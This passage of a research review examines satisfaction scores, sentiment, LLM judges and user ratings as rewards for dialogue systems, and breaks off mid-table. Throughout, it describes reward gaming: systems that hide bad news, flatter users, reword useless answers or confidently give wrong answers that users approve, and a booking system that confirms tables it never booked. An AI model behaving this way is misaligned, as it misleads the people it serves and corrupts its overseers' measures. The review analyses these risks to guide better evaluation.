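| Annie (voice dialling) | 0.25 | 0.33 | help requests, −0.33 | 41% |
| ELVIS (email) | 0.21 | 0.47 | time, −0.15 | 38% |

Success and recognition accuracy matter in all five, but the weight on success varies by a factor of two, and the third predictor differs even between two versions of TOOT that do the same job. *Evaluating Competing Agent Strategies for a Voice Email Agent*, however, found that only recognition accuracy and the number of user turns contributed significantly to satisfaction. Together they explained 42% of its variance.

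A predictor of dissatisfaction also doesn't necessarily cause it. Apologies, for example, can predict dissatisfaction because they follow an agent's mistakes. If a designer used Annie's formula as a reward, the system could raise its score by no longer telling callers that help is available.

Larsen also doubts the theory behind the model. He sees no hard evidence that satisfaction rises in a straight line with performance, and notes that studies of recognition accuracy have found curved relationships, sometimes with a threshold where the slope changes abruptly. Even the best formula for the banking trial left about half of the variation in users' attitudes unexplained. Larsen adds that nobody had published evidence that the questions in the PARADISE survey measure what they are supposed to measure.

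*The PARADISE Evaluation Framework*, by Hajdinjak and Mihelič, reproduces a version of that survey with eight questions. Users say, among other things, whether the system understood them, how often it was sluggish, whether it was easy to find the message they wanted and whether they would use the system regularly. The sum of their answers therefore mixes manner, effort and ease of use, and none of the questions covers whether the information was correct. The paper also cites Hone and Graham's objection that adding up the answers makes sense only if all the questions measure the same thing.

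They also ran two experiments with a telephone service for weather forecasts, with 76 users in one and 68 in the other. In both, a hidden person replaced the speech recogniser so that recognition errors would not mask the effects of other factors. That person also chose the responses in the first experiment, while a new dialogue manager chose them in the second. For each experiment, the researchers fitted a formula to the answers to four survey questions that they thought reflected dialogue management. The two formulas explained 59% and 46% of the variance but shared no predictors.

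In the first experiment, the strongest predictor of dissatisfaction was how often users heard that the forecast they wanted was not available. A reward based on that formula would penalise the system for telling users that it had no data. In the second experiment, the frequency of these messages had no significant effect. Hajdinjak and Mihelič suggest that the new dialogue manager was better at steering users towards forecasts it did have. If they are right, a change in the system's behaviour was enough to invalidate the old weights. Training also changes behaviour, so weights fitted to an early version of a system may no longer hold by the time training ends.

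The model has also worked poorly on conversations between people. In *PARADISE-style Evaluation of a Human-Human Library Corpus*, Passonneau, Alvarado and colleagues applied it to conversations between librarians and people looking for books, and found that success and costs alone did not predict satisfaction well. Two other measures helped somewhat. One was how often the speakers talked over each other during off-task chat, which the researchers take as a sign of rapport. The other was the number of requests that weren't for a particular book, which reflects how often the librarian found a specific book to meet such a request.

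Defenders of the framework can reply that Walker and colleagues warned against generalising from one system and never claimed the weights would transfer. They proposed repeating the analysis on many tasks to see which factors generalise. The framework also lets evaluators add new predictors, as Passonneau and colleagues did. *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), a review, argues that a satisfaction score captures something that other evaluation methods often miss.

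Larsen himself calls PARADISE a powerful tool for comparing similar systems or successive versions of one system. His users filled in a validated 20-statement questionnaire that was quite different from AT&T's, but the results were similar. He concludes that either the method is not very sensitive to the choice of questions or both questionnaires measure the same underlying attitude. The second explanation would partly answer his objection about validation.

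*Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System* gives an example of the diagnostic use that Larsen has in mind. Users preferred a version of TOOT that could adapt its dialogue strategy. The fitted formula helped to explain this preference, because the versions differed on the measures with the largest weights. Diagnostic uses like this are a better argument for using PARADISE as a metric than as a reward.

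### Interaction quality

PARADISE requires users to fill in surveys and the evaluator to know the users' goals. Interaction quality is an alternative measure that requires neither once a designer has trained a program to estimate it. Experts review recorded dialogues and, after every turn, rate the conversation so far from 5 (satisfied) to 1 (extremely unsatisfied). Researchers use experts because users' own ratings vary widely.

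The standard training data consists of 200 calls to Let's Go, a bus information line whose callers really wanted to catch a bus. Three experts scored each of the 4,885 turns, and the median became the official score. Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues, in *Domain-independent User Satisfaction Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Learning*, trained a classifier on these scores in 2017. Its 16 inputs include:

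- whether the speech recogniser returned a result, and how confident it was
- whether the system asked the same question as in the previous turn
- whether the system was asking, stating or confirming something
- counts and averages of such events over the last three exchanges and over the whole call

None of the inputs describes buses or the caller's goal, so a designer can use the same estimator for restaurants or laptops.

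The estimator identified the exact score with an average recall of 0.55 across the five levels, compared with 0.69 for human annotators and 0.20 for guessing. Its estimate was within one point in 89% of cases. The estimator's figures were too high because each turn was a separate example, so turns from the same call could appear in both the training and the test data. When Ultes (2020), in *Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs*, kept all turns from a call in the same set, the same estimator's recall fell to 0.44. His new estimator, a recurrent neural network, reached a recall of 0.54 and was within one point 94% of the time.

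Satisfaction generally seems harder to predict than task success. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes a model that identified task success with 94.7% accuracy but the level of satisfaction with only 34.4%. Experts may also rate a conversation differently from the user who took part in it. In one study in the same survey, users rated each turn on a number pad during the call. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) applies this approach to language models, collecting feedback on individual replies from the original users. It argues that a single score per conversation can hide the few turns that decide whether a particular user is satisfied.

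### Estimated satisfaction as a reward

Ultes and colleagues kept the usual turn penalty of 1 but replaced the 20 points for success with points for the estimated interaction quality, iq, at the end of the dialogue. A dialogue of T turns then earns

5(iq − 1) − T

Two successful calls from their experiments show the difference. In one, the user asks for an expensive European restaurant. The system repeats its greeting, asks about the price range three times in a row and finally recommends a café. In the other, the system checks the type of food twice but otherwise makes progress. The calls take seven and six turns, with estimated scores of 1 and 4. The success reward gives them 13 and 14 points, whereas the interaction quality reward gives them −7 and 9.

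*On the Applicability of a User Satisfaction-based Reward for Dialogue Policy Learning* (Ultes, Miehle and Minker, 2017) found in an early simulation that this kind of reward could work at least as well as task success. Ultes and colleagues then tested whether it transfers. They took the estimator trained on bus calls and used it in six other domains, covering restaurants and hotels in each of two cities, laptops and televisions. Each system trained on 1,000 simulated dialogues, at three rates of simulated misunderstanding. The table averages their results over the six domains.

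| Misunderstandings | Reward in training | Success | Turns | Estimated quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | success | 93.2% | 5.8 | 3.1 |
| 0% | interaction quality | 92.5% | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| 15% | success | 73.0% | 7.2 | 2.7 |
| 15% | interaction quality | 70.7% | 6.2 | 3.3 |
| 30% | success | 59.5% | 8.2 | 2.5 |
| 30% | interaction quality | 55.2% | 7.5 | 2.9 |

The transfer worked well when there were no misunderstandings, even though the estimator had no information about the tasks. When there were misunderstandings, the new reward led to fewer completed tasks. Success rates differed significantly in four of the 18 comparisons, all in favour of the system trained on task success. The largest gap was for hotels in Cambridge, where the new reward lowered the success rate from 79% to 66%. The gains in estimated quality are less informative, because the same estimator supplied both the reward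 and the final score.

Ultes and colleagues suggest that on a noisy line, a call that succeeds after many misunderstandings is hardly more satisfying than one that fails. This would weaken the incentive to succeed. For instance, if successful calls score 3 and failed ones 2, success is worth only 5 points instead of 20, so an extra question is worth asking only if it raises the chance of success by more than 20 percentage points instead of 5. The shorter dialogues in the table fit this explanation.

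The newer estimator narrowed the gap in task completion. In Ultes's simulations across five domains, with a 30% misunderstanding rate, systems trained on success completed 83% of tasks, compared with 81% for those trained with the old estimator and 82% for those trained with the new one. Dialogues were also slightly shorter with the new estimator than with the success reward, at 7.7 turns instead of 8.2. Ultes did not test these systems on real people.

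The 2017 study included a trial with real users, recruited online to phone the Cambridge restaurant system. The researchers trained two policies with each of three rewards: reported success, estimated interaction quality, and the user's own satisfaction rating on a six-point scale. For the success reward, they trained only on calls where the user's report matched the known goal. All three rewards led to similar success rates. Users were slightly more satisfied with the systems trained on interaction quality or satisfaction ratings than with those trained on success.

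The trial is modest evidence that users were happier, because it had only two policies per reward and no significance tests on these differences. It is better evidence that a system can learn this task from real people without a reward that depends on their goals. Ultes and Maier (2021) draw the same conclusions in *User Satisfaction Reward Estimation Across Domains* from a longer series of experiments with simulated and real users.

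The system can learn only from problems that affect the estimator's score. For the Friday call, the estimator would lower the score because of the three repeated questions, but it would not detect that the system had recorded the wrong day. If the caller had noticed the mistake during the call, her objections would have lengthened the call and lowered the score, but a mistake she discovers only at the restaurant does not affect the reward.

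### Satisfied with a wrong answer

Such mistakes are easier to miss when the answer is difficult to check. For *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment* (2026), Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues hired 49 programmers to use GitHub Copilot to find out whether a medical records system met 148 requirements based on US privacy law. For each requirement, Copilot had to judge how well the software met it, explain why and point to the relevant code. Two experts had worked out the correct answers.

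The programmers agreed with 91% to 94% of the assistant's assessments. But on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is an exact match with the experts' answers, its judgements scored 0.38 and its code locations scored 0.20. For example, one requirement was that the system have procedures for creating passwords. The assistant pointed to the code for resetting passwords instead, and the participant chose "strongly agree".

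The researchers also fitted a PARADISE formula to satisfaction surveys from 32 of the dialogues. Users were more satisfied when replies were shorter, when fewer turns simply supplied information and when the assistant took the initiative more often. Task success was the last predictor to be eliminated from the formula, with a p-value of 0.13. Its exclusion is weak evidence that success didn't affect satisfaction, because 32 dialogues are very few for choosing among 21 possible predictors, and a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected. The finding that users gave inaccurate answers high approval rests on much more data.

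Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues warn against training an agent on their formula, since this would make wrong answers more convincing rather than rarer. A short, confident reference to the wrong file scores as high as one to the right file, and higher than a long explanation of why the question is difficult.

Ultes and colleagues defend satisfaction as a reward by arguing that users, not designers, decide whether to keep using a system. They add that researchers adopted task success because it correlates with satisfaction. The argument is strong when users can judge the result themselves, as they usually can with a restaurant recommendation. It is much weaker for the password question, where the user approves of the answer because he doesn't know it is wrong, and may never find out.

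A designer can also reward both task success and user satisfaction. Ultes and colleagues suggested this as a remedy for the lower success rates on noisy lines, and Ultes and Maier (2021) later analysed what systems learn from several rewards at once in *Blending Task Success and User Satisfaction*. If the designer simply adds the two scores, a high satisfaction score can make up for a wrong booking. The designer can prevent this by awarding points for satisfaction only when the task has succeeded.

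## Inferring satisfaction from sentiment and transcripts

Few users fill in surveys, and experts cannot score every call by hand, but every conversation leaves a transcript. Designers have therefore tried to infer satisfaction from what users write or say. The most common method is sentiment analysis, which labels text as positive, negative or neutral. Older programs look up words such as "great" and "terrible" in a list, while newer ones are language models that take each word's context into account. A designer who uses these labels as a score assumes that a conversation was good if the user's words were positive.

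Inferring satisfaction from sentiment depends on three conditions, each of which often fails: users express what they feel, their feelings are about the conversation, and those feelings accurately reflect how well it served them.

Many users hide their feelings out of politeness. *What sentiment analysis can't see* (Potteiger, 2026) describes a customer of a fundraising platform who wrote a few civil messages about a refund that would not go through, thanked the agent, then rated the conversation 1 out of 5 and called it "too convoluted". Other users are sarcastic. A caller who hears the same question for the third time might say "Wonderful, let's do this again", which a word list scores as positive. Language models should catch most remarks like this, but they cannot help when users leave without comment. A user who leaves because the first answer solved the problem may produce the same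 transcript as one who leaves because it was useless.

Users may also express feelings about something other than the chatbot's performance. A woman who asks her bank's chatbot to close her late father's account may write mostly about his death, even though the chatbot tells her which document to send and closes the account the same day. A man whose flight has been cancelled may call the airline a disgrace while its chatbot finds him another flight in three turns. Both conversations would get a negative sentiment score, although the chatbots did well.

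Finally, users can be wrong about how well the system served them. For example, a caller might thank the system for booking her a table on Friday before she learns that it recorded Thursday.

### How well tone predicts ratings

Potteiger measured how much these problems matter in 70,450 support conversations from the fundraising platform. Customers had rated 3,911 of them from 1 to 5. A language model labelled the customer's tone in each conversation and, in response to a separate prompt, estimated their overall satisfaction. It did not have access to the ratings.

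| | Tone | Estimated satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the customer's rating | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Share of low ratings (1 to 3) detected | 30% | 31% |
| Share of warnings that were correct | 29% | 51% |

Only 9% of the ratings were low, so a low rating was about three times as likely when the tone was negative. But negative tone missed 70% of dissatisfied customers, and most of the customers it flagged were not dissatisfied. Asking the model directly about satisfaction produced fewer false alarms but found no more of the dissatisfied customers, perhaps because many of them didn't express their dissatisfaction in the text. Potteiger works at Dimension Labs, which sells this kind of analysis and so has an interest in showing that it outperforms sentiment analysis.

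Tone and estimated satisfaction disagreed in 44% of conversations, but most of these disagreements were mild. In about four-fifths of them, the tone was neutral and estimated satisfaction was high, as one would expect when people write to a help desk in a businesslike way. The tone was negative and estimated satisfaction was high, as with the angry passenger, in about 8% of all conversations.

### Rewarding positive words

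A company that tracks average monthly tone can tolerate many of these errors, because grieving and sarcastic customers probably make up a similar share each month. Training a system to draw positive words from users is riskier. Suppose a booking system earns one point for every positive message from the caller. It could ask what the occasion is, congratulate her on her daughter's birthday and collect several points before it searches for a table. If the restaurant is full, telling her so would bring a disappointed reply, while another question about the party would not. The system would learn to steer towards pleasant subjects and put off bad news. Chit-chat systems are even more prone to this problem, because they have no task-completion reward to outweigh it.

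A penalty for signs of frustration is safer than a bonus for positive words, because a system cannot earn points by avoiding a penalty. But it can avoid the penalty by ending the call, so it still needs a reward for completing the task.

### Penalising frustration on a bus information line

In *Sentiment Adaptive End-to-End Dialog Systems*, Shi and Yu (2018) make the best case for sentiment as a reward, using a system of this kind. They argue that a user's frustration gives the system feedback at every turn, without anyone needing to know the user's goal. They labelled the sentiment of 517 turns from calls to the Let's Go bus information line and trained a classifier on them. Of these turns, 253 were negative, 254 neutral and only 10 positive.

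They then trained a simple bus information system on simulated users. The basic reward was 20 for success, −10 for failure and −1 for every other turn. In the sentiment versions, some turns instead received

−5 P(negative) − P(neutral) + 10 P(positive)

where the classifier supplies the three probabilities. Simulated users have no feelings, so for each turn the researchers looked for a real caller who had heard the same questions equally often, and used that caller's behaviour as the classifier's input. This input did not include any words. It consisted of interruptions, repeated questions, requests to start over, and use of the telephone keypad, which callers tend to resort to when the system keeps mishearing them. If a turn showed none of these signs, the reward stayed at −1.

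Only 36% of turns had a matching real caller. The first sentiment version used a randomly chosen caller for the other turns. The second instead subtracted 2.5 for a repeated question and 1 if the question was not repeated, and the third also subtracted 1 for each interruption.

| Reward | Success rate after training |
|---|---|
| Basic reward, no sentiment | 92.4% |
| Sentiment, random where there was no match | 93.8% |
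| Sentiment, with a penalty for repeated questions | 94.1% |
| Sentiment, with penalties for repeated questions and interruptions | 94.3% |

All three sentiment rewards led to shorter dialogues and significantly higher success rates than the basic reward. The system also learned faster with them. After about 5,000 training dialogues, the version with both penalties succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 55% for the basic reward.

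Shi and Yu explain the shorter dialogues by saying that the system adapts to the user's sentiment and avoids unnecessary actions. But dialogues also became shorter when most of the sentiment was random, and that version achieved about three-quarters of the gain in success. A simpler explanation is that the sentiment reward works mainly as a larger turn penalty. If the classifier's probabilities match the proportions in the labelled turns, the average sentiment reward is

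−5 × 0.489 − 0.491 + 10 × 0.019 ≈ −2.7

The system therefore often loses more than the usual 1 point on a turn with a randomly chosen caller, whatever it has just done. A larger turn penalty penalizes wasted questions more heavily, and in a task with three slots and a limit of 15 turns, a system that wastes fewer turns also succeeds more often. Training another system with a turn penalty of 2 or 3 and no sentiment would test this explanation, but the experiment did not include that comparison.

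Raising the penalty for repeated questions from 2.5 to 5 made little difference, but raising it to 10 lowered the success rate sharply. Shi and Yu think the system then gave too much weight to repetition and too little to real sentiment. A 10-point penalty is also as large as the penalty for failing the whole call, which would discourage the system from repeating a question even when it had misheard the answer.

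The experiment supports penalising signs of trouble in a task-oriented system, but not rewarding positive words. The formula would be risky with more cheerful users, because the system would earn as much reward for two delighted replies as for finding the right bus.

Shi and Yu also gave the system the sentiment label as an input instead of a reward. Adding the label to a system trained to imitate recorded calls raised the share of calls in which it chose every action correctly from 6.05% to 6.55%. In one example, it responded to a frustrated caller by rephrasing its question and adding a sample answer. The gain is small, but a system that uses sentiment only to choose its next action is not rewarded for producing positive words.

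### Estimators trained on the wrong kind of text

Many sentiment programs learn from product reviews and other short texts that stand alone. Rojas-Barahona (2021), in *Is the User Enjoying the Conversation?*, objects that such programs treat text out of context. Reviewers write for strangers and usually state an opinion. But a caller who answers "downtown" for the third time is probably annoyed, and only the earlier turns show that she is repeating herself. A "no" may be a complaint or simply the answer to "Do you need anything else?"

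Rojas-Barahona trained a neural network on 400 complete Let's Go calls that annotators had scored for interaction quality. The network combines the words in each turn, then the turns in the call, and it worked best with up to 100 turns of context. It identified the exact score slightly better than the best earlier estimator (an average recall of 55% compared with 54%), although it used only the text and no data from the speech recogniser.

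The next step was to put these estimates into the reward formula of Ultes and colleagues and train systems with simulated users.

| Task | Success with the task reward | Success with estimated quality | Turns, task reward | Turns, estimated quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus times, four search criteria | 99% | 99% | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| Bus times, six search criteria | 81% | 97% | 11 | 8.9 |
| Restaurants | 99% | 44% | not given | not given |

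On the harder bus task, the estimator led to more completed tasks than rewarding completion directly. This is probably because it scores some failed calls higher than others, which helps a system that has only 1,000 dialogues to learn from. The size of the gain is uncertain because the results come from three training runs per reward, with no simulated mishearing.

The estimator failed badly on the restaurant task, and its results varied widely between runs. What it had learned about good and bad calls on a bus line did not carry over to restaurants. Earlier estimators, which relied on signs such as repeated questions, transferred much better. Rojas-Barahona's objection to product reviews, that a program that learns satisfaction from one kind of text may misread another, therefore also applies to this estimator when it is used outside the bus line.

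### Language models as judges of satisfaction

Large language models are trained on almost every kind of text, so they may avoid this problem. A designer can give an LLM judge the whole transcript and ask how satisfied the user was, but the judge's accuracy varies greatly between settings.

The best result, a correlation of 0.65, comes from another Dimension Labs study, *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (Hong and Potteiger, 2026), which compared a model's estimates with customers' own ratings of a consumer-goods company's chat assistant. Hong and Potteiger then read the 83 conversations in which the estimate and the rating differed by at least two points. The model had overestimated satisfaction in 39 of these, and in 23 of those the assistant was fluent and courteous but left the customer's task partly undone. In one, the customer asked where to buy a 1.8 kg pack of the product, and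 the assistant kept offering general guidance. The model estimated a rating of 4, but the customer gave a 1. A system trained on these estimates would be rewarded for courtesy whether or not it answered the question.

The model underestimated satisfaction in the other 44 conversations, 29 of which ended with the problem unsolved. One customer's order was missing a large bag of the product. The assistant could not fix this but took down the details, and she gave a rating of 5, while the model had estimated 2. The model's estimate arguably reflected the outcome better than her rating did.

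Other studies found much weaker links with users' own judgements. *Evaluating Speech-to-Text x LLM x Text-to-Speech Combinations for AI Interview Systems* (2025) reports that most of its LLM judge's scores had a correlation with user satisfaction below 0.11. The scores agreed closely with each other, so a judge can be consistent without measuring what users care about. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four judges tried to predict which parts of a personalised research assistant's work its users had disliked. The judges had the same background material as the users, plus six examples, but did no better than always guessing the most common answer.

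LLM judges also have to outperform very simple rules. In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026) first tested four models on 1,636 conversations between strangers who later reported how well they went. The highest correlation was 0.32. The researchers then tested the judges on calls to book or change a flight, where human raters had compared pairs of calls on whether the agent completed the task.

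| Method | Agreement with human raters on task success |
|---|---|
| Individual human raters | 84.2% |
| Always prefer the shorter call | 65.0% |
| Best LLM judge | 64.7% |

These judges were small open models, so the strongest current models might do better. In the flight-call dataset, the shorter call was usually better, whereas in the dataset of conversations between strangers, preferring the longer one distinguished clear successes from clear failures 83.2% of the time. A judge that learned how length relates to quality in one setting would therefore be wrong in the other.

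Some studies validate LLM judges against outside readers instead of users. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), readers decided which of two systems the user would find more satisfying. LLM judges agreed with them in 59.0% of ratings, while two readers agreed with each other in 47.4%. The judges score higher than people on this measure partly because the readers often disagreed or called a tie. Even high agreement would show only that the judge rates transcripts as outside readers do, and readers, like programs, can miss a polite customer's frustration.

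### The course of a conversation

A transcript also contains patterns that do not depend on what any single message says. In *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, Gooding and Grefenstette (2025) tested whether these patterns predict satisfaction. They used about 2,100 conversations in which participants stated a goal, talked to an AI assistant and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5.

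The researchers converted each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for messages with similar meanings. They treated each embedding as a point and the conversation as a path through these points. They used this path to calculate how much the assistant repeated itself, how far each user message moved from the previous reply, and how far the conversation drifted from the stated goal. They also measured pauses and the length of turns.

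They trained a model on these measurements to predict ratings and compared it with an LLM judge that read the text. The test used 5,423 pairs of conversations from 76 users, where the two conversations in each pair had different ratings. For each user, the researchers trained the model on other people's ratings and checked how often it scored the higher-rated conversation higher.

| Basis for the prediction | Correct pairs |
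|---|---|
| Course of the conversation | 68.2% |
| LLM judge reading the text | 70.0% |
| Both | 80.2% |

The first two results are statistically indistinguishable, but combining the two methods helped considerably. Their predictions differed for 38.7% of pairs. The course of the conversation was more informative for brainstorming (74.4%, compared with 67.5% for the judge), and the text was more informative for accessibility support (75.1%, compared with 70.6%), where users tended to say more directly whether they were satisfied. Including the user's goal in the judge's input slightly lowered its accuracy. Gooding and Grefenstette suspect that the judge then gave too much weight to whether replies were on topic and too little to signs of frustration.

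The comparison somewhat favors the model that used the course of the conversation, because it was trained on participants' ratings, while the LLM judge had only instructions. Part of the gain from combining the two may come from that training, and an LLM judge trained on the same ratings might narrow the gap.

Despite the paper's title, the researchers did not train an assistant on this reward, and some of the patterns would be easy to exploit. Repetitive replies were strongly linked to dissatisfaction, so an assistant could raise its score by rewording the same useless answer. Satisfaction was higher when the assistant's turns lasted more seconds, so it might also learn to respond more slowly. Satisfaction was highest when a poor first reply led into a steady conversation, so the reward could even encourage the assistant to start badly. These measurements are better suited to finding conversations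 to review.

### What the next message reveals

Users often react to a reply in their next message by thanking the system, correcting it or repeating the request. Researchers call this implicit feedback, because nobody asked for a rating. It can contain information that a judge who sees only the original reply does not have.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested this by planting errors in 2,000 answers to difficult questions, mostly about programming and mathematics. One error removed the condition from a database command meant to delete inactive accounts, so it would delete every account. A larger and a smaller language model then tried to improve each answer, once with a simulated user message that explained the correction and once without. The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 cases of critical follow-up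 messages from real conversations.

They also asked a stronger model to compare the two revisions of each answer without showing it the user's message. The last column of the table covers only cases where only the revision with feedback fixed the problem, so a good judge should always prefer that revision.

| Errors | Model revising the answer | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the fixed answer |
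|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | larger | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Planted | smaller | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Real | larger | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real | smaller | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The feedback helped in every case, and even a message saying only that something was wrong had some effect. In a smaller test with planted errors, feedback raised the smaller model's success from 49.2% to 59.5%. The judge often failed to choose the better answer, doing so in 54.6% of cases. Some of the other cases may have been ties, which the judge could also declare.

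Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that a model has trouble judging errors it could not have corrected by itself. They tested this by having the larger model judge the smaller one's revisions. The larger model preferred the fixed answer 87.7% of the time when it could fix the error without help, and 72.2% of the time when it needed feedback. The "can not" in their title is therefore too strong, but the user's message helps most with the errors that the larger model judges least well.

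The results for real conversations are less reliable. A language model judged whether each revision had fixed the problem, and its verdicts matched a human check well on the planted errors (a kappa of 0.81) but poorly on the real ones (0.24). Real feedback is also harder to interpret. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a commentary on OpenAI's usage study, notes that human annotators barely agreed on the quality of interactions in the study's validation sample (a kappa of 0.13).

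Using follow-up messages as a reward also requires deciding which complaints are the system's fault. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. Penalising the first recipe could teach the system to question everyone about their diet before answering. They kept only feedback that would apply to anyone who asked the same question, which was 47.9% of what they found. A reply that draws no complaint may still be bad, and a system that is penalised only when users object benefits from errors they are unlikely to notice.

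### When a transcript is enough

A transcript is enough to detect problems that are visible in the conversation itself. A careful reader can see when the system asks the same question three times, ignores a request or contradicts what the user has said. Even for these problems, the designer should first check the judge against ratings from users of the same kind of system, because its accuracy varies so much between settings.

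No judge, however capable, can distinguish a user who left satisfied from one who gave up if their conversations have the same text. The best it can do is give both the average satisfaction of people who leave such a transcript. That average is also hard to check, because most silent users never give a rating. Hong and Potteiger's model estimated an average satisfaction of 3.62 for customers who answered a survey and 2.91 for those who did not, but no ratings exist to confirm the second figure.

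Training can make an average satisfaction score inaccurate even if it was accurate before. If a restaurant's phone booking system learns to confirm tables it has not booked, its transcripts and scores stay the same, and the designer can discover the problem only by checking the bookings or asking callers after their visit.

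## Errors in user ratings and manual labels

A designer can ask users how the conversation went, or pay annotators to judge it afterwards by reading or listening to it, instead of inferring satisfaction from a transcript. Researchers call a user's answer about whether the system completed the task "subjective success". Users and annotators make different mistakes because they have access to different information.

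| | The user | The annotator |
|---|---|---|
| What the user wanted | knows, but may forget details of an assigned task | has to work it out, unless the researchers supply the goal |
| How the conversation felt | knows | infers it from words or tone of voice |
| Details of earlier turns | remembers some of them | can look them up |
| Whether the booking or answer is correct | often cannot tell | can tell only with the right records or expertise |

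An annotator with access to the system's log could notice that a table requested for Friday was recorded as Thursday, an error the caller would miss. But the annotator might give full marks to a correct booking at a restaurant that the caller found disappointing and accepted out of politeness. On technical subjects, even a complete record may not be enough to judge an answer. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues had people check 110 revised answers to difficult questions, the annotators set 16 aside because they didn't know the subject well enough.

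### The 2011 live-learning experiment

Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues (2011) measured how often callers' reports are wrong and how the errors affect a system that learns from them, in *On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction*. They trained a telephone guide to restaurants, pubs and bars in Cambridge with real callers instead of a simulator. Over 24 days, 252 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, made 2,960 rated calls. Each call had an assigned task, such as finding a pub that allows children and has a television, then getting its address, phone number and postcode.

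At the end of each call, the caller pressed 1 if she believed she had completed the task and 0 if not. The system earned 20 points for a 1 and nothing for a 0, and lost a point for every turn. It started by choosing actions at random and updated its policy after every call. In one early call, the caller asked whether a pub allowed children and the system replied with the pub's phone number. It ended the call by confirming that she wanted a French restaurant.

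The system needed far fewer than the usual 100,000 or so dialogues because it used a Gaussian process. This statistical method estimates the value of an action from its results in similar situations and calculates how uncertain each estimate is. After 680 calls, callers reported success about as often as with a policy trained on a simulator.

The researchers knew every task, so they could compare callers' reports with objective success. They counted a task as complete only if the system had provided all the information the task specified. The last row of the table is the difference between the two probabilities above it, multiplied by 20 points.

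| | Random policy | During learning | Policy trained on a simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 114 | 2,960 | 466 |
| Tasks completed | 17.7% | 53.8% | 63.7% |
| Callers who reported success | 36.3% | 76.9% | 85.7% |
| Probability of reporting success if the task was complete | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Probability of reporting success if it was incomplete | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Expected reward gap between complete and incomplete tasks | 10.8 | 7.4 | 5.2 |

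If reports were perfectly accurate, a completed task would earn 20 points more than an incomplete one. The average difference was only 10.8 points under the random policy and 5.2 under the policy trained on a simulator, so the training signal weakens as the system improves.

A smaller gap changes which policy is best, because the turn penalty stays the same. An extra question is worth asking only if it raises the chance of completing the task by 5 percentage points with a gap of 20, about 9 with a gap of 10.8 and about 19 with a gap of 5.2. A system that already performs fairly well would therefore learn to skip questions it should ask. It would also learn more slowly, because detecting the difference between complete and incomplete tasks from ratings alone takes about three times as many calls under the policy trained on a simulator as under the random one.

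The random policy completed only about 20 tasks, so its probability of 0.80 and the initial gap of 10.8 are imprecise. But the rise from 0.26 to 0.68 is much too large to be due to chance.

Gašić and colleagues suggest that callers easily notice failure when a system behaves irrationally, but that once it behaves sensibly, they find success and failure harder to tell apart and tend to report success. The failures may also have changed. A random policy may fail to find any suitable pub. With a trained policy, the caller may get the right pub and miss only a postcode she forgot to ask for, so she has some reason to report success.

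The researchers warn that their objective measure is imperfect for the same reason, since it depends on callers following their instructions and asking for everything on the list. Errors in that measure therefore account for some of the disagreement in the table. Callers also penalised bad behaviour in calls that succeeded. Under the random policy, one in five reported failure even though the system had given them all the information.

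### What wrong rewards do to learning

When training continued beyond the first 680 calls, the success rate rose and fell in a cycle of about 1,500 calls. Reported and objective success moved together at first but diverged around dialogue 1,500.

Speech recognition was worse in the later calls, which could account for some of the decline in performance. At a given recognition error rate, callers were more likely to report success in the second half of the experiment than in the first. But worse recognition does not explain why callers' reports stopped matching the objective measure. The cycle may also be partly due to chance, because the experiment was a single training run and success rates fluctuated considerably even in simulations with perfect rewards.

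A separate simulation compared the effects of wrong rewards and misunderstandings. In one condition, the system misunderstood the simulated user at random rates of up to 50%. In another, it understood everything but received a wrong reward in 30% of dialogues. The wrong rewards lowered the success rate much more, probably because a system can recover from a misheard word by asking again but cannot check a reward.

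Gašić and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, a learning system needs only the average reward to be right. More data therefore helps with errors that cancel out, but wrong success reports don't cancel out. If 30% of reports are reversed, a success earns 14 points on average instead of 20, and a failure earns 6 instead of 0. The gap between them stays at 8 points however much data the system collects. In the live experiment, the gap was slightly smaller.

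### Why users give wrong ratings

*Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Optimisation* (Su, Gašić and Young, 2018) lists several reasons for inaccurate user reports. Paid callers forget parts of the task, and some worry that reporting a failure will affect their payment. Real customers have their own goals, so they are less likely to forget them, but they may say a call went well to be polite.

Forgetting is mostly a problem for researchers who assign tasks. Politeness and worry about payment matter more for training, because they push ratings in one direction. They also affect ratings of failed calls the most, since a caller whose call succeeded has no reason to misreport it.

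### Do annotators agree with users?

Annotators have no reason to be polite to the system, so a designer might prefer their labels to users' ratings. Chu, Ai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, tested whether annotators' ratings can replace users' ratings. They recruited 51 people to ask questions they wanted answered and 25 others to act as a search assistant. The users rated each conversation from 0 to 4. Three annotators then read the conversation, tried to put themselves in the user's position and rated it on the same scale.

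The three annotators' agreement was slightly worse than chance, with a kappa of −0.13, but in more than 85% of cases they all gave the same grade or one of them differed by a single grade. They mainly had trouble distinguishing "satisfied" from "highly satisfied". Chu and colleagues then had them reconsider the disputed conversations in several stages.

| Stage | Agreement between annotators (kappa) | Same grade as the user |
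|---|---|---|
| Original ratings | −0.13 | 33% |
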